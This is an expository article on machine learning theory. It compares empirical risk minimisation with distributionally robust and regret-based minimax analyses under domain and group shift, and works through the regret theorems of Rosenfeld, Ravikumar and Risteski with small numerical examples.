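# Empirical risk minimisation and explicit regularisation under distribution shift: what minimax analysis shows

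## Domains, groups and the one-shot worst-case game

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model. It selects, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true values. ERM works well when later data resemble the training data, but it can fail when they differ, which is called distribution shift. For example, a tumour detector may do well in the hospitals that supplied its training slides but badly in a new one. Similarly, a model that is right about most people may be wrong about most members of a small minority.

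In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) concluded that ERM, or a version of it with added noise, is minimax-optimal, meaning that no other method does better in the worst case (often only up to a constant factor). They also concluded that regularisation, a deliberate restraint on fitting, is essential. Whether these conclusions hold depends on which possibilities the worst case is taken over, as a very small example shows.

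### Risk, average loss and restraint

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the logic of ERM. Examples (x, y), each an input and its label, come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. The risk of a model is its expected loss under that distribution. The learner can't compute this risk without knowing the distribution, so it minimises the average loss over the n training examples instead. Vapnik then asks whether the risk of the resulting model approaches the lowest possible risk as n grows, and how fast.

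Whether a low training error implies a low error on new data depends on how flexible the models are. Vapnik's measure of flexibility for yes-or-no classifiers is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. With many more examples than that, a low training error is good evidence of a low error on new data. With too few, even zero training error does not guarantee it. One remedy is weight decay, the simplest form of explicit regularisation, which adds a penalty γ‖w‖² on the size of the model's weights w to the average loss. Early stopping, which halts training before the model has fitted everything, is also explicit in the sense that the person training the model chooses when to stop. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) call it implicit in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, but they use it, like a strong weight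 penalty, to keep the model from fitting the training data exactly.

All of Vapnik's analysis rests on the word "fixed". The test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Domains and groups

Suppose the data come from several distributions, each called a domain, or an "environment" in many papers. A domain might be one hospital or one camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, represents the training and test data as two mixtures of domains with different weights. This formulation covers two rather different problems.

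In domain generalisation, the test domains are all new. The wildlife photographs in WILDS come from 323 camera traps, and a model must recognise animals at traps it was not trained on. In the tumour dataset Camelyon17, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes it, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, so a model that has learned one laboratory's way of staining slides is likely to do badly. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten large pretrained models for tissue images and found that every one strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, it was because the image resembled others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen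 and colleagues later evaluated 20 such models and found none fully robust. Correcting both the stains and the models' internal representations did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

The other problem is group shift, in which the training data already contain every kind of case and only the proportions change. A group is a known subpopulation of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, mostly matching bird to habitat. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. A model can score well on average by relying on the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds on land. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

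In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) justify letting only the group proportions change by arguing that data collected in the same situation, such as one time and place, are likely to "share the same destiny" when conditions change. For example, a rural clinic and a general hospital see different mixes of patients (*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, 2025). A change in group proportions differs from covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input stays the same. If two groups differ in how labels relate to inputs, a new mix of the groups changes the overall relation as well.

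Real problems often combine the two. The satellite images in WILDS come from several world regions, and the test images cover the same regions as the training images but in later years. A standard model reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa.

When the training data are divided into m domains or groups, the ERM objective is p₁R₁ + … + pₘRₘ, where Rᵢ is the risk on group i and pᵢ is that group's share of the data. These shares can depend on how the data happened to be collected. For example, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, group patients by the combination of medical tests they received, so each share depends on how often doctors happened to order that combination.

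### The learner moves first

Abraham Wald supplied the framework for worst-case reasoning in a 1939 paper that defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, according to MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald*. The framework is a game in which a learner chooses a model, and an imagined adversary then inspects it and picks, from an agreed set, the test distribution on which it does worst. The minimax choice is the model whose worst outcome is least bad.

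In machine learning this is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and everything hangs on the agreed set. A broad one, such as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, can leave the learner guarding against cases that would never arise, as Sagawa and colleagues point out. Group DRO uses a narrower set, all mixtures of the known groups:

min over θ, max over q, of q₁R₁(θ) + … + qₘRₘ(θ), where every q ≥ 0 and q₁ + … + qₘ = 1.

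Here θ denotes the model's parameters and q the adversary's mixture. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) uses the same objective for a model trained on data from many separate holders, when the future proportions of their data are unknown. The mathematics is the same if "group" is replaced by "domain" throughout.

The possible mixtures q form a simplex. For two groups it is a line segment, for three a triangle, and each corner, or vertex, puts all the weight on a single group. The adversary seems to have infinitely many options, but this is an illusion. Once the learner has fixed θ, the risks are simply m numbers, and the adversary is taking a weighted average of them. No average exceeds its largest entry, and putting all the weight on the largest entry attains it. A linear function on a simplex peaks at a vertex, so

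max over q of q₁R₁(θ) + … + qₘRₘ(θ) = max(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ)).

Rosenfeld and colleagues state this as their first proposition. The argument uses only the fact that the risk on a mixture of domains is the same mixture of their risks, so a model that does tolerably on each training domain also does tolerably on every mixture of them. It doesn't depend on how the risks vary with θ, so it holds for neural networks as well as linear models.

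The worst domain depends on θ, so training only on the currently worst domain may make another domain the worst. In practice, the learner can only minimise the largest training loss among the groups. Sagawa and colleagues call the difference between the worst-group risk and this largest training loss the worst-group generalisation gap, and it determines the outcome of their experiments.

### Weights below zero

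Mixtures of the training domains may cover too small a range of shifts. If two hospitals differ a little in some respect, a third may differ a lot in the same respect. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) therefore lets the adversary choose from a larger set of weightings, called bounded affine combinations. The weights λ₁ to λₘ must still sum to one, but each may be as low as −α. With two domains and α = 0.5, for instance, the adversary may put weight 1.5 on one domain and −0.5 on the other.

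This game also reduces to a finite maximum, by a short argument from Krueger and colleagues. Let M be the largest risk, and write each risk as M − d, where the shortfall d is zero for the worst domain and never negative. Because the weights sum to one, the adversary's total is

M − (λ₁d₁ + … + λₘdₘ).

Weight on a domain with a positive shortfall lowers the total, so the adversary makes that weight as small as the rules permit. Every domain except the worst gets −α, and the worst gets the remainder, 1 + (m − 1)α. Substituting gives

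(1 + mα) · max(R₁, …, Rₘ) − α · (R₁ + … + Rₘ).

There are again only m candidates, one for each domain that might be worst. Setting α = 0 gives group DRO. As α grows, the objective penalises differences between the risks more heavily, and the learner may do best to raise its risk on an easy domain just to bring the risks closer together.

Depending on the data, negative weights may or may not correspond to a possible distribution. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, has two training domains. The probability that a green digit belongs to the upper half (5 to 9) is 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. In the test domain it is 0.1. Mixtures of the training domains can only give probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, but an adversary with α = 7 can reach the test domain with weights of 8 and −7, since 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. In other cases the weights give negative probabilities,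 which no dataset can have. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore apply the weights to the risks, which are well defined either way.

### Two domains, worked through

Suppose a model predicts the same number β for every case. The right answer is always 0 in domain A and always 1 in domain B, so the risks under squared loss are β² and (β − 1)² respectively. Domain A supplies 90% of the data and domain B supplies 10%.

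ERM minimises 0.9β² + 0.1(β − 1)², which equals (β − 0.1)² + 0.09, so it gives β = 0.1. The minimax choice is β = 0.5. As β moves from 0 to 1, the risk in A rises and the risk in B falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal.

| Choice of β | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average, 90/10 | Worst mixture | Worst bounded affine combination, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
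| 0.5 (minimax) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 1.21 is 1.5 × 0.81 − 0.5 × 0.01. At β = 0.5 the risks are equal, so any weights that sum to one give the same total, even if some are negative. The minimax choice in the extrapolation game is therefore still 0.5, but it nearly triples the average risk on the 90/10 data.

So ERM is not minimax-optimal in the one-shot game. More data would not change this, because the table already uses the true risks. Allowing a generous constant factor would not make ERM optimal either. If we multiply the loss in B by 100 and let B's share of the data shrink towards zero, ERM approaches β = 0, where the worst risk is 100, while β = 1 has a worst risk of 1. Any claim that ERM is minimax-optimal must therefore be about some other quantity.

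ERM could still have found the minimax answer, β = 0.5, if the data had been split equally between A and B. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a general version of this result. For finitely many domains with differentiable risks, every local solution of the DRO problem is a stationary point (a place where the slope is zero) of the average risk on some mixture of the domains. If the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped in the parameters, that point is a minimum, and DRO amounts to ERM on well-chosen proportions. Without convexity, it may be a local maximum. The right proportions also depend on the losses and the domains, so one cannot know them in advance. When a model fits every domain exactly, the proportions hardly matter, since every weighted average of the training losses is already close to zero.

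Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the noisiest domain can dominate the minimax choice. If the labels in B carry noise of variance 1, the risk there becomes (β − 1)² + 1 and the minimax choice moves to β = 1. This is ideal for B but leaves A with a risk of 1, even though no model could remove the noise in B. The paper also studies a correction that subtracts from each domain's risk the lowest risk attainable there, which restores β = 0.5 in the example. It proves that the adversary still gains nothing from mixing domains under this correction. Konti and colleagues use the same correction for patients with few test results, whose outcomes are harder to predict however well one trains the model. The subtraction makes no difference to ERM, because it only shifts the average risk by a constant.

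### Three quantities and an ambiguous word

The table reports worst-case risk, which is a fixed model's highest expected loss over a set of test distributions. This definition does not involve time or sample size.

Regret concerns a game of many rounds. In round t the learner plays βₜ, the adversary picks a combination of the domains, and the learner pays the resulting risk fₜ(βₜ). After T rounds the regret is

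f₁(β₁) + … + f_T(β_T) − min over β of [f₁(β) + … + f_T(β)],

the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This can reverse the ranking in the table. Suppose domain B turns up ten times running. A learner who plays the one-shot minimax choice β = 0.5 every time pays 2.5 in total, while β = 1 would have cost nothing, so the regret is 2.5 and grows with every further round. A learner who starts at 0.5 and then applies ERM to the rounds seen so far moves to β = 1 after the first round, with a total regret of 0.25. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove their optimality results for regret, against the worst sequence an adversary could choose.

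Excess risk from finite samples, the quantity behind Vapnik's question about speed, is the risk of the trained model minus the lowest attainable risk on the same target distribution. It shrinks as data accumulate. A minimax result for excess risk takes the worst case over the distributions that might have generated the data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) contains such a result for linear models of two groups. Its estimator has the lowest worst-case excess risk attainable from the same observations. In the two-domain example, ERM on n random cases from the 90/10 population has an expected excess risk of 0.09/n. With a hundred cases that is only 0.0009, but the risk in domain B is still about 0.81.

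The literature uses "interpolation" for two unrelated things. For domains, it means forming mixtures with non-negative weights, and extrapolation means going beyond those mixtures. For training, it means fitting every training point exactly. Rosenfeld and colleagues use both senses, writing of interpolating the training domains and also of neural networks "in the interpolation regime". Neither kind of interpolation implies the other, since the model β = 0.5 handles every mixture of A and B but fits no training point exactly. A large neural network can also fit all of Waterbirds exactly and still fail when waterbirds on land become common.

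## Regret theory for mixtures of the training domains

ERM lost the one-shot game because the adversary could choose the domain that ERM had neglected. Over many rounds, that domain enters the data and ERM's fit adjusts to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the adversary may play any mixture of the training domains in every round, the worst-case regret of every learner grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and ERM's regret grows no faster than that. How much this rate matters in practice depends on the constant in front of the logarithm and on what the learner observes.

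### The repeated game

Nature first fixes m domains and a loss function, and the learner has a convex set of possible parameters, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each round t then runs as follows:

1. The learner picks parameters βₜ.
2. The adversary sees βₜ and picks a mixture λₜ of the domains.
3. The learner pays fₜ(βₜ), where fₜ = λₜ,₁R₁ + … + λₜ,ₘRₘ is the risk on that mixture.

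The regret after T rounds is, as before, the sum of these payments minus what the best single model in hindsight would have paid.

The training domains only determine what the adversary may play, and the learner has not trained on them before round 1. In ordinary domain generalisation, a model is trained on m domains and then tested on a new one. The game reproduces this if the adversary plays each training domain once and then plays the test domain in round m + 1. After each round t, the learner knows the whole function fₜ, which gives the risk of every possible model on that round's mixture.

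The theorem assumes that each domain's risk is strongly convex, with a second derivative between σ_min > 0 and σ_max in every direction. It also assumes that the parameter set contains the best model for every mixture.

The two domains of the earlier example fit this description, with risks β² in A and (β − 1)² in B and β between 0 and 1. If the adversary puts weight w on B, the risk is

(1 − w)β² + w(β − 1)² = (β − w)² + w(1 − w).

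The last term doesn't depend on β, so it cancels out of the regret. The rest is a guessing game in which the learner picks a number β, the adversary picks a number w, and the learner's loss is the squared distance between them. Under ERM, β is the average of all the past w's.

### Why regret rather than total loss

If the learner only tried to keep its total loss low against an adversary who always replies with the worst mixture, the game would just repeat the one-shot game. The learner would make the minimax choice every time (β = 0.5 in the example, with a loss of 0.25 per round), the adversary would give the same reply, and later rounds would add nothing new. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the more general point that, without assumptions about where the data come from, nothing meaningful can be proved about the total loss itself. Subtracting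 the loss of the best fixed model removes the part that no single model could have avoided.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also want to give credit for adaptation. If a learner keeps playing the minimax choice and keeps meeting the same test mixture, it has good reason to expect that mixture again and should switch to the model that suits it. The one-shot analysis gives no credit for switching because it treats every round as adversarial. They reply to those who prefer the one-shot criterion that "distribution shift is rarely adversarial". People want good worst-case performance as a guarantee, but hardly anyone believes that the next hospital was chosen to make the model fail. A learner may therefore take an avoidable loss occasionally, provided that its regret per round keeps falling. They keep the one-shot criterion for safety-critical uses, where one mistake can be fatal, and offer regret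 as a supplement.

When regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model for any sequence of domains. If the domains are drawn at random from a wider population, the best fixed model is eventually the one with the lowest risk on the population as a whole. If the sequence is so adversarial that the best fixed model uses no signal that varies between domains, the learner's average loss approaches that model's loss. The learner doesn't need advance information about which case applies.

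### A lower bound for every learner

The value of the game, Vₜ, is the regret after t rounds when both sides play optimally. Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues had already shown in *Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games* that this value grows as log t when the adversary may choose any strongly convex loss with a bounded slope. An adversary who must mix m known risks is far weaker, so one might expect a learner who knows all m risks in advance to achieve regret that grows more slowly than log t.

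It can't, according to Theorem 1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues. For every t,

Vₜ > g²σ_min / (16σ_max²) · log t,

with the natural logarithm. The number g measures how steep a slope the adversary can always find:

g = min over β, max over λ, of ‖∇f_λ(β)‖,

where f_λ is the risk on mixture λ and ∇ denotes its gradient, the vector of slopes. Wherever the learner stands, the adversary looks for the mixture whose risk is steepest at that point. The learner can stand where even the steepest slope is mild, and g is the slope that remains. A steep slope matters because a slightly different model would then have done noticeably better, and regret counts exactly that.

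In the example, the slopes are 2β in A and 2(β − 1) in B. At β = 0.5 they are 1 and −1, and at any other point one of them is steeper, so g = 1. If a single model were best in every domain, all the slopes would be zero there, so g would be zero and the bound would be trivial. That is the right result, because ERM would find that model after one round and add no further regret. The number of domains doesn't appear in the bound, so twenty hospitals whose best models nearly coincide can force less regret, by this measure, than two whose best models are far apart.

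### Why each round costs about 1/t

The proof follows a recursion that Abernethy and colleagues used for the richer game. Let b be the model with the lowest total loss over the first t − 1 rounds. The old total is flat at b and has a curvature of at most (t − 1)σ_max, so replacing b by another model z raises it by at most ½(t − 1)σ_max‖z − b‖². It follows that round t adds at least

fₜ(βₜ) − fₜ(z) − ½(t − 1)σ_max‖z − b‖²

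to the regret, for any z. The adversary now looks for a mixture and a z that make this large, and its method depends on where the learner has gone.

If the learner's squared distance from b is at least g²/(8tσ_max²), the adversary plays the average of all the past mixtures, which is itself a mixture and has b as its best model. Taking z = b, curvature alone implies that the learner's loss exceeds b's by at least ½σ_min times the squared distance, and so by at least g²σ_min/(16tσ_max²).

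If the learner has stayed close to b, the adversary plays a mixture with a slope of at least g at βₜ. In hindsight, a model slightly further downhill would now be better, so the proof sets z = b − ∇fₜ/(2tσ_max). To a first approximation, this step lowers the loss on the new round by ‖∇fₜ‖²/(2tσ_max), and it raises the total loss on the old rounds by at most a quarter of that. The reduction shrinks as t grows because a large step would add too much loss on the old rounds.

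A learner who relies on past rounds does badly if the next round is different, and one who hedges against a change does badly if the next round is similar. In either case, round t adds regret of order 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t exceeds log t, summing over rounds gives the logarithm in the theorem.

However, the proof for the nearby learner has a gap: a reversed sign in one inequality in the preprint's appendix means that it overlooks a learner who has already shifted slightly towards the surprising outcome. Suppose that B has come up in each of the first t − 1 rounds, so that b = 1. A learner who plays 1 − 1/(2t) keeps the additional regret to at most 1/(4t²), whatever mixture the adversary picks. According to the proof, the adversary can force at least 1/(32t), which is larger than 1/(4t²) when t exceeds 8.

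The logarithmic rate still holds, because a competent adversary does not let the history become so one-sided. In *The Minimax Strategy for Gaussian Density Estimation*, Takimoto and Warmuth describe an adversary for squared loss who draws one of two outcomes each round with a biased coin and keeps the bias secret. After t rounds the learner can estimate the bias only to within a squared error of order 1/t, and the best guess depends on the bias, so each round again adds about 1/t to the regret. The same reasoning applies to any two domains whose best models differ. It doesn't prove the constant g²σ_min/(16σ_max²) for every set of domains, although that constant holds by a wide margin in the two-domain example.

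### ERM is Follow-The-Leader

Follow-The-Leader is an old strategy in online learning, the study of learners who predict and update in alternation. In each round it plays the model that would have done best so far:

βₜ₊₁ = the β that minimises f₁(β) + … + fₜ(β).

In this game every fₛ is the risk on some domain or mixture, so Follow-The-Leader minimises the summed risk over all rounds so far. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that this is ERM, with each round counted as an equal-sized block of data.

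The upper bound on its regret comes from earlier work on general strongly convex losses. If Gₛ is the slope of the adversary's loss at the learner's parameters in round s, ERM's regret after t rounds is at most

G₁²/(2σ_min) + G₂²/(4σ_min) + … + Gₜ²/(2tσ_min),

which is of order log t when the slopes are bounded. To see why, imagine a learner who could include round s in its data before playing round s. Such a learner would have no regret at all. ERM lags behind it by a single round, and one extra round among s moves the minimiser by no more than about Gₛ/(sσ_min). Multiplying this distance by the slope Gₛ gives a cost of order 1/s.

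The upper and lower bounds have the same rate, so ERM is minimax-optimal in rate for mixtures of the training domains. Against the richer adversary, Abernethy and colleagues prove that Follow-The-Leader is exactly optimal, including the constant, under a technical limit on how far the learner may move from the current minimiser.

Rosenfeld and colleagues derive a corollary for the usual case, where a model has trained on t domains and is given one more. The additional regret is at least of order 1/t, and ERM achieves this rate. They believe this is the first such bound for single-round domain generalisation. The lower bound does not hold for the one-sided history above, so the corollary is safer as a statement about optimal play than about every possible history.

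Low regret doesn't guarantee low risk on the next domain. Suppose A and B alternate. After any even number t of rounds, ERM predicts 0.5 and its risk on the next domain is 0.25, whether t is 10 or 10,000. The additional regret is only 0.25/(t + 1), because the best model in hindsight must also fit all the rounds and incurs nearly the same 0.25. Seeing more domains brings ERM closer to the best compromise, but it doesn't reduce the risk on the next domain when that compromise is poor.

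### A thousand rounds with two domains

In the example, g = 1 and both curvatures are 2, so the lower bound is (1/32) log t, or about 0.22 after 1,000 rounds. No slope between 0 and 1 exceeds 2, so the upper bound for ERM is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. The bounds settle the rate of growth, but they differ by a factor of about 35. They therefore don't rule out another learner whose worst-case regret is a small fraction of ERM's.

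*Efficient Minimax Strategies for Square Loss Games*, by Koolen, Malek and Bartlett, closes the gap for this particular game by solving a family of games that includes it, under the name of the Brier game. The game's value after T rounds is (γ₁ + … + γ_T)/4, where γ_T = 1/T and γₜ₋₁ = γₜ + γₜ². For T = 1,000 this is about 1.34.

Round t raises ERM's regret by exactly (βₜ − wₜ)²/t, where βₜ is the average of the earlier w's. ERM's worst case is a sequence that alternates between the two domains. Starting from 0.5, ERM has a regret of about 2.35 on that sequence after 1,000 rounds.

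| After 1,000 rounds | Regret |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for every learner (Theorem 1) | 0.22 |
| Best possible learner, worst sequence | 1.34 |
| ERM, worst sequence | 2.35 |
| General upper bound for ERM | 7.5 |

Most of the factor of 35 therefore comes from loose bounds. ERM's worst-case regret is within a factor of two of the best possible learner's, and the ratio slowly tends to one as the game goes on. ERM's worst-case regret grows as ¼ log T, while the value of the game, by a formula of Takimoto and Warmuth, grows as ¼(log T − log log T).

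The learner that achieves 1.34 is ERM with a little explicit regularisation. Takimoto and Warmuth show that the optimal guess is the past average pulled slightly towards the centre of the permitted range, which is 0.5 in the example. Adding a penalty c(β − 0.5)² to the summed risk gives the same guess. In a game of 1,000 rounds, c starts at about 6 and falls to 1 in the last round. The learner behaves as if it had seen a few extra rounds of an even mixture of A and B. The centre, 0.5, is also the minimax choice in the one-shot game.

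This schedule requires knowing T in advance. Without knowing T, a fixed penalty with c = 1 still keeps the regret below ¼(1 + log T), which is about 1.98 after 1,000 rounds.

Regularisation thus lowers the worst-case regret in this game without changing the leading term. The reduction is useful for moderate T, but this analysis does not show that regularisation is essential. Its role here is also unusual, because it protects the learner from an adversarial order of domains rather than from noise in the training data.

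### Exact risks, curved losses and equal rounds

The game has no such noise. The learner sees the risk functions themselves, as if every domain came with unlimited data, so a model's measured performance on a domain it has seen is its true performance there, and overfitting can't occur. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't cover a large network that fits its training images exactly and then fails on new ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the statistical difficulty of the game by the number of domains, not the number of examples.

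Logarithmic regret depends on the curvature of the losses. With linear losses, Follow-The-Leader can suffer regret proportional to T, as Abernethy and colleagues note. Suppose β ranges from −1 to 1 and the losses are ½β, −β, β, −β and so on. The running total slopes up after one round and down after the next, so Follow-The-Leader alternates between −1 and 1. Its loss is 1 in every round from the second on, while β = 0 would have had no loss.

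The usual fix is to add a penalty that keeps the model from changing sharply between rounds. This gives Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, and Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, builds much of the field's theory around it. Even with the best strategy, regret for linear losses is of order √T rather than log T. Explicit regularisation is needed here even when the risks are known perfectly, because the losses have no curvature.

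Neural networks do not have convex losses, and strong convexity is demanding even for linear regression. If one input is always zero in some domain, the risk there does not depend on that input's weight, so σ_min is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that they treat only the strongly convex case, and suggest extending the analysis to all convex losses.

The theorem also departs from practice by counting every round equally. On the pooled 90/10 data of the earlier example, ERM chose β = 0.1, whereas Follow-The-Leader, having seen A once and B once, chooses 0.5. Both are ERM, but they weight the data differently. The theorem covers only the second weighting, so it does not justify pooling data in whatever proportions they arrive.

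Low regret does not protect a rare domain either. If A appears in nine of ten rounds, the best single model in hindsight is again β = 0.1, with a risk of 0.81 in B. A learner can match that model, and so have no regret, while failing every time B appears. A stricter measure lets the benchmark change from round to round. Orabona devotes a chapter to such measures, the best known of which is dynamic regret. When the domains alternate, a benchmark that switches between β = 0 and β = 1 has zero loss, and ERM's loss is at least 0.25 higher in every round.

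The remark that test domains are seldom adversarial is a fair defence of regret against the one-shot criterion, but it also weakens the case for ERM, because the lower bound depends on the existence of an adversarial sequence. Suppose that A comes up ten times and then B comes up ten times, as might happen when a clinic replaces its scanner. ERM starts at 0.5 and incurs a total loss of about 5.6, most of it while its average slowly moves towards B. A learner that starts at the same point and then always plays the best model for the previous round incurs a total loss of 1.25, which is less than the best fixed model's loss of 5. If the domains alternated, the same learner would incur a loss of 1 in nearly every round. Choosing between the two methods requires a belief about how domains follow one another, and Rosenfeld and colleagues claim only that no method can improve on ERM without additional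 assumptions.

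## Regret theory beyond the training domains

A new domain may lie outside every mixture of the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also analyse the repeated game with bounded affine combinations, whose weights may be as low as −α. The other rules stay the same.

A mixture of bowl-shaped risks is also bowl-shaped, but negative weights let the adversary subtract one risk from another, which can leave a straight line or a dome. ERM's logarithmic regret in Theorem 1 depended on curvature, which the adversary can now remove. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove three theorems about this harder game and conclude that "ERM remains minimax optimal". This is true of ERM with added noise or, in some games, a penalty, but plain ERM can have regret proportional to the number of rounds.

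### An adversary who sees each move

By Theorem 2, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. The proof needs only two domains. For α = 1 their risks are β² and β⁴ + ½β², and we can let β range from −2 to 2. With weight 2 on β² and weight −1 on β⁴ + ½β², the adversary obtains the loss

2β² − (β⁴ + ½β²) = 1.5β² − β⁴.

This loss is zero at β = 0, rises to about 0.56 near β = 0.87, and then falls steeply to −10 at β = 2. The adversary looks at the learner's β and replies as follows:

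- If β is strictly between −1 and 1, it plays 1.5β² − β⁴, and the learner's loss is zero or more.
- Otherwise it plays β², and the learner's loss is at least 1.

Suppose the learner stays between −1 and 1 in at most half of the rounds. Its total loss is then at least T/2, while β = 0 would have had a total loss of zero. If the learner stays there in more than half of the rounds, its total loss is still not negative, but β = 2 would have had a loss of −10 in each of those rounds and 4 in each of the others, for a total below −3T. In both cases the regret is at least T/2. The limits on β matter because 1.5β² − β⁴ has no lower bound when β can be any real number, as Rosenfeld and colleagues allow, and a single round with that loss then makes the regret infinite.

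In an appendix, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a regression task with these risks. The model predicts β²z₁ + βz₂ from two inputs, and the right answer is always 0. The model β = 0 therefore makes no errors in either domain. If the adversary could only mix the domains, ERM would find this model after one round and add no further regret. The model β = 2 has a risk of 4 in one domain and 18 in the other. It is the best model in hindsight only because the 18 has a negative weight, which gives a total of 2 × 4 − 18 = −10. Oddly, the learner thus has high regret relative to a model that makes errors in both domains.

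### Hiding the next move

In Theorem 2 the adversary sees β before choosing the weights. Picking β at random helps a learner only if the adversary must commit to the weights before the draw, but in that case it helps a great deal.

Plain ERM can't use this advantage, because anyone who knows the past losses can compute its next choice. The adversary could therefore compute all T losses before the game begins, so ERM has linear regret even against a sequence fixed in advance. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness when the losses need not be convex. In one version of their construction, the learner picks a point between −1 and 1, and the adversary centres a tent-shaped loss of height ½ and width 1 on it, so the learner loses ½ in every round. Each tent has an area of at most ¼ and the segment has length 2, so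 the loss averaged over the segment is at most ⅛ per round, and some fixed point does at least that well over the whole game.

Their remedy is Follow-The-Perturbed-Leader (FTPL), an established method that they analyse for non-convex losses. For a model with d parameters, round t runs as follows:

1. The learner draws a random vector σ with d entries, each from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η.
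2. It plays the β that minimises f₁(β) + … + fₜ₋₁(β) − σ·β.
3. It observes the new loss fₜ.

Follow-The-Perturbed-Leader (FTPL) adds a random linear term, σ·β, to the total loss before the learner minimises it. Without this term it would be Follow-The-Leader, so Rosenfeld and colleagues describe FTPL as a noisy variant of ERM.

The case of a single parameter shows why tilting helps. Let β range over an interval of length D, and let no loss have a slope steeper than L. The regret is at most L times the total distance that the learner's choice moves from round to round, plus an average cost of D/η for the tilt itself. A larger σ pulls the choice to the right. Suggala and Netrapalli show that raising σ by slightly more than L moves the choice at least as far to the right as the new loss could have moved it. Now plot the choice before and after the new loss as two curves against σ. A horizontal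 shift of L is enough to bring one curve past the other, and neither can rise by more than D in total, so the area between them is at most LD. If the noise spreads σ over a range of about 1/η, the expected movement per round is at most ηLD. The expected regret is therefore at most

ηL²DT + D/η,

which is 2LD√T when η = 1/(L√T). More noise steadies the choice but makes each choice worse, and the best compromise gives a regret of order √T.

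Suggala and Netrapalli prove a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T for d parameters and T rounds. For a neural network with a million parameters, d^(3/2) is a billion, so the bound on average regret per round would not become small until after about 10¹⁸ rounds. They add that a smaller "effective dimension" can replace d when most parameters are confined to a narrow range.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that FTPL keeps its guarantee against an adversary who sees all the learner's past choices, provided that the learner draws fresh noise in each round. Only the current draw must stay hidden. Their remaining theorems use a weaker, "oblivious" adversary who fixes the sequence before the game. This makes their lower bounds stronger, since even this adversary can force the regret.

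### The price of finding the lowest point

In step 2 of FTPL, the learner must find the global minimum of a function that may have many local minima. Suggala and Netrapalli assume an optimisation oracle, a routine that returns an approximate global minimum. They consider this reasonable because simple methods such as gradient descent seem to come close to global optima even for deep networks. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), which uses FTPL, approximates the oracle by first smoothing the losses so that gradient methods can work on them.

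Theorem 3 shows that achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard, even against a sequence fixed in advance. This means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

The proof uses the problem of finding the size γ of the largest stable set in a graph. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of them, and a stable set is a set of vertices with no line between any two. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find γ, even to within a factor of two. Motzkin and Straus showed in 1965 that 1/γ is the minimum of βᵀ(I + A)β over all vectors β whose entries are non-negative and sum to one, where I is the identity matrix and A has a 1 for each joined pair of vertices and a 0 everywhere else.

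Take three vertices in a row, with the middle one joined to both ends. The largest stable set consists of the two ends, so γ = 2. Because the entries of β sum to one, the expression becomes

β₁² + β₂² + β₃² + 2β₁β₂ + 2β₂β₃ = 1 − 2β₁β₃.

Its minimum is ½, which equals 1/γ, and occurs at β = (½, 0, ½), where all the weight is on the stable set. If all the weight is on the middle vertex, the value is 1 and the slope is zero in every permitted direction, so a learner that only follows slopes could get stuck there.

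The adversary can build this loss from two strongly convex risks. With α = 1, the risks are ½βᵀ(3I + A)β and 2‖β‖², and weights of 2 and −1 give βᵀ(I + A)β. The adversary plays this loss in every round. The best fixed model loses ½ per round, so a learner whose regret is below T/3 has an average loss between 0.5 and about 0.83. The reciprocal of that average is between 1.2 and 2, which is within a factor of two of γ. The same steps work for a graph of any size, so a fast learner with sublinear regret would also approximate γ quickly.

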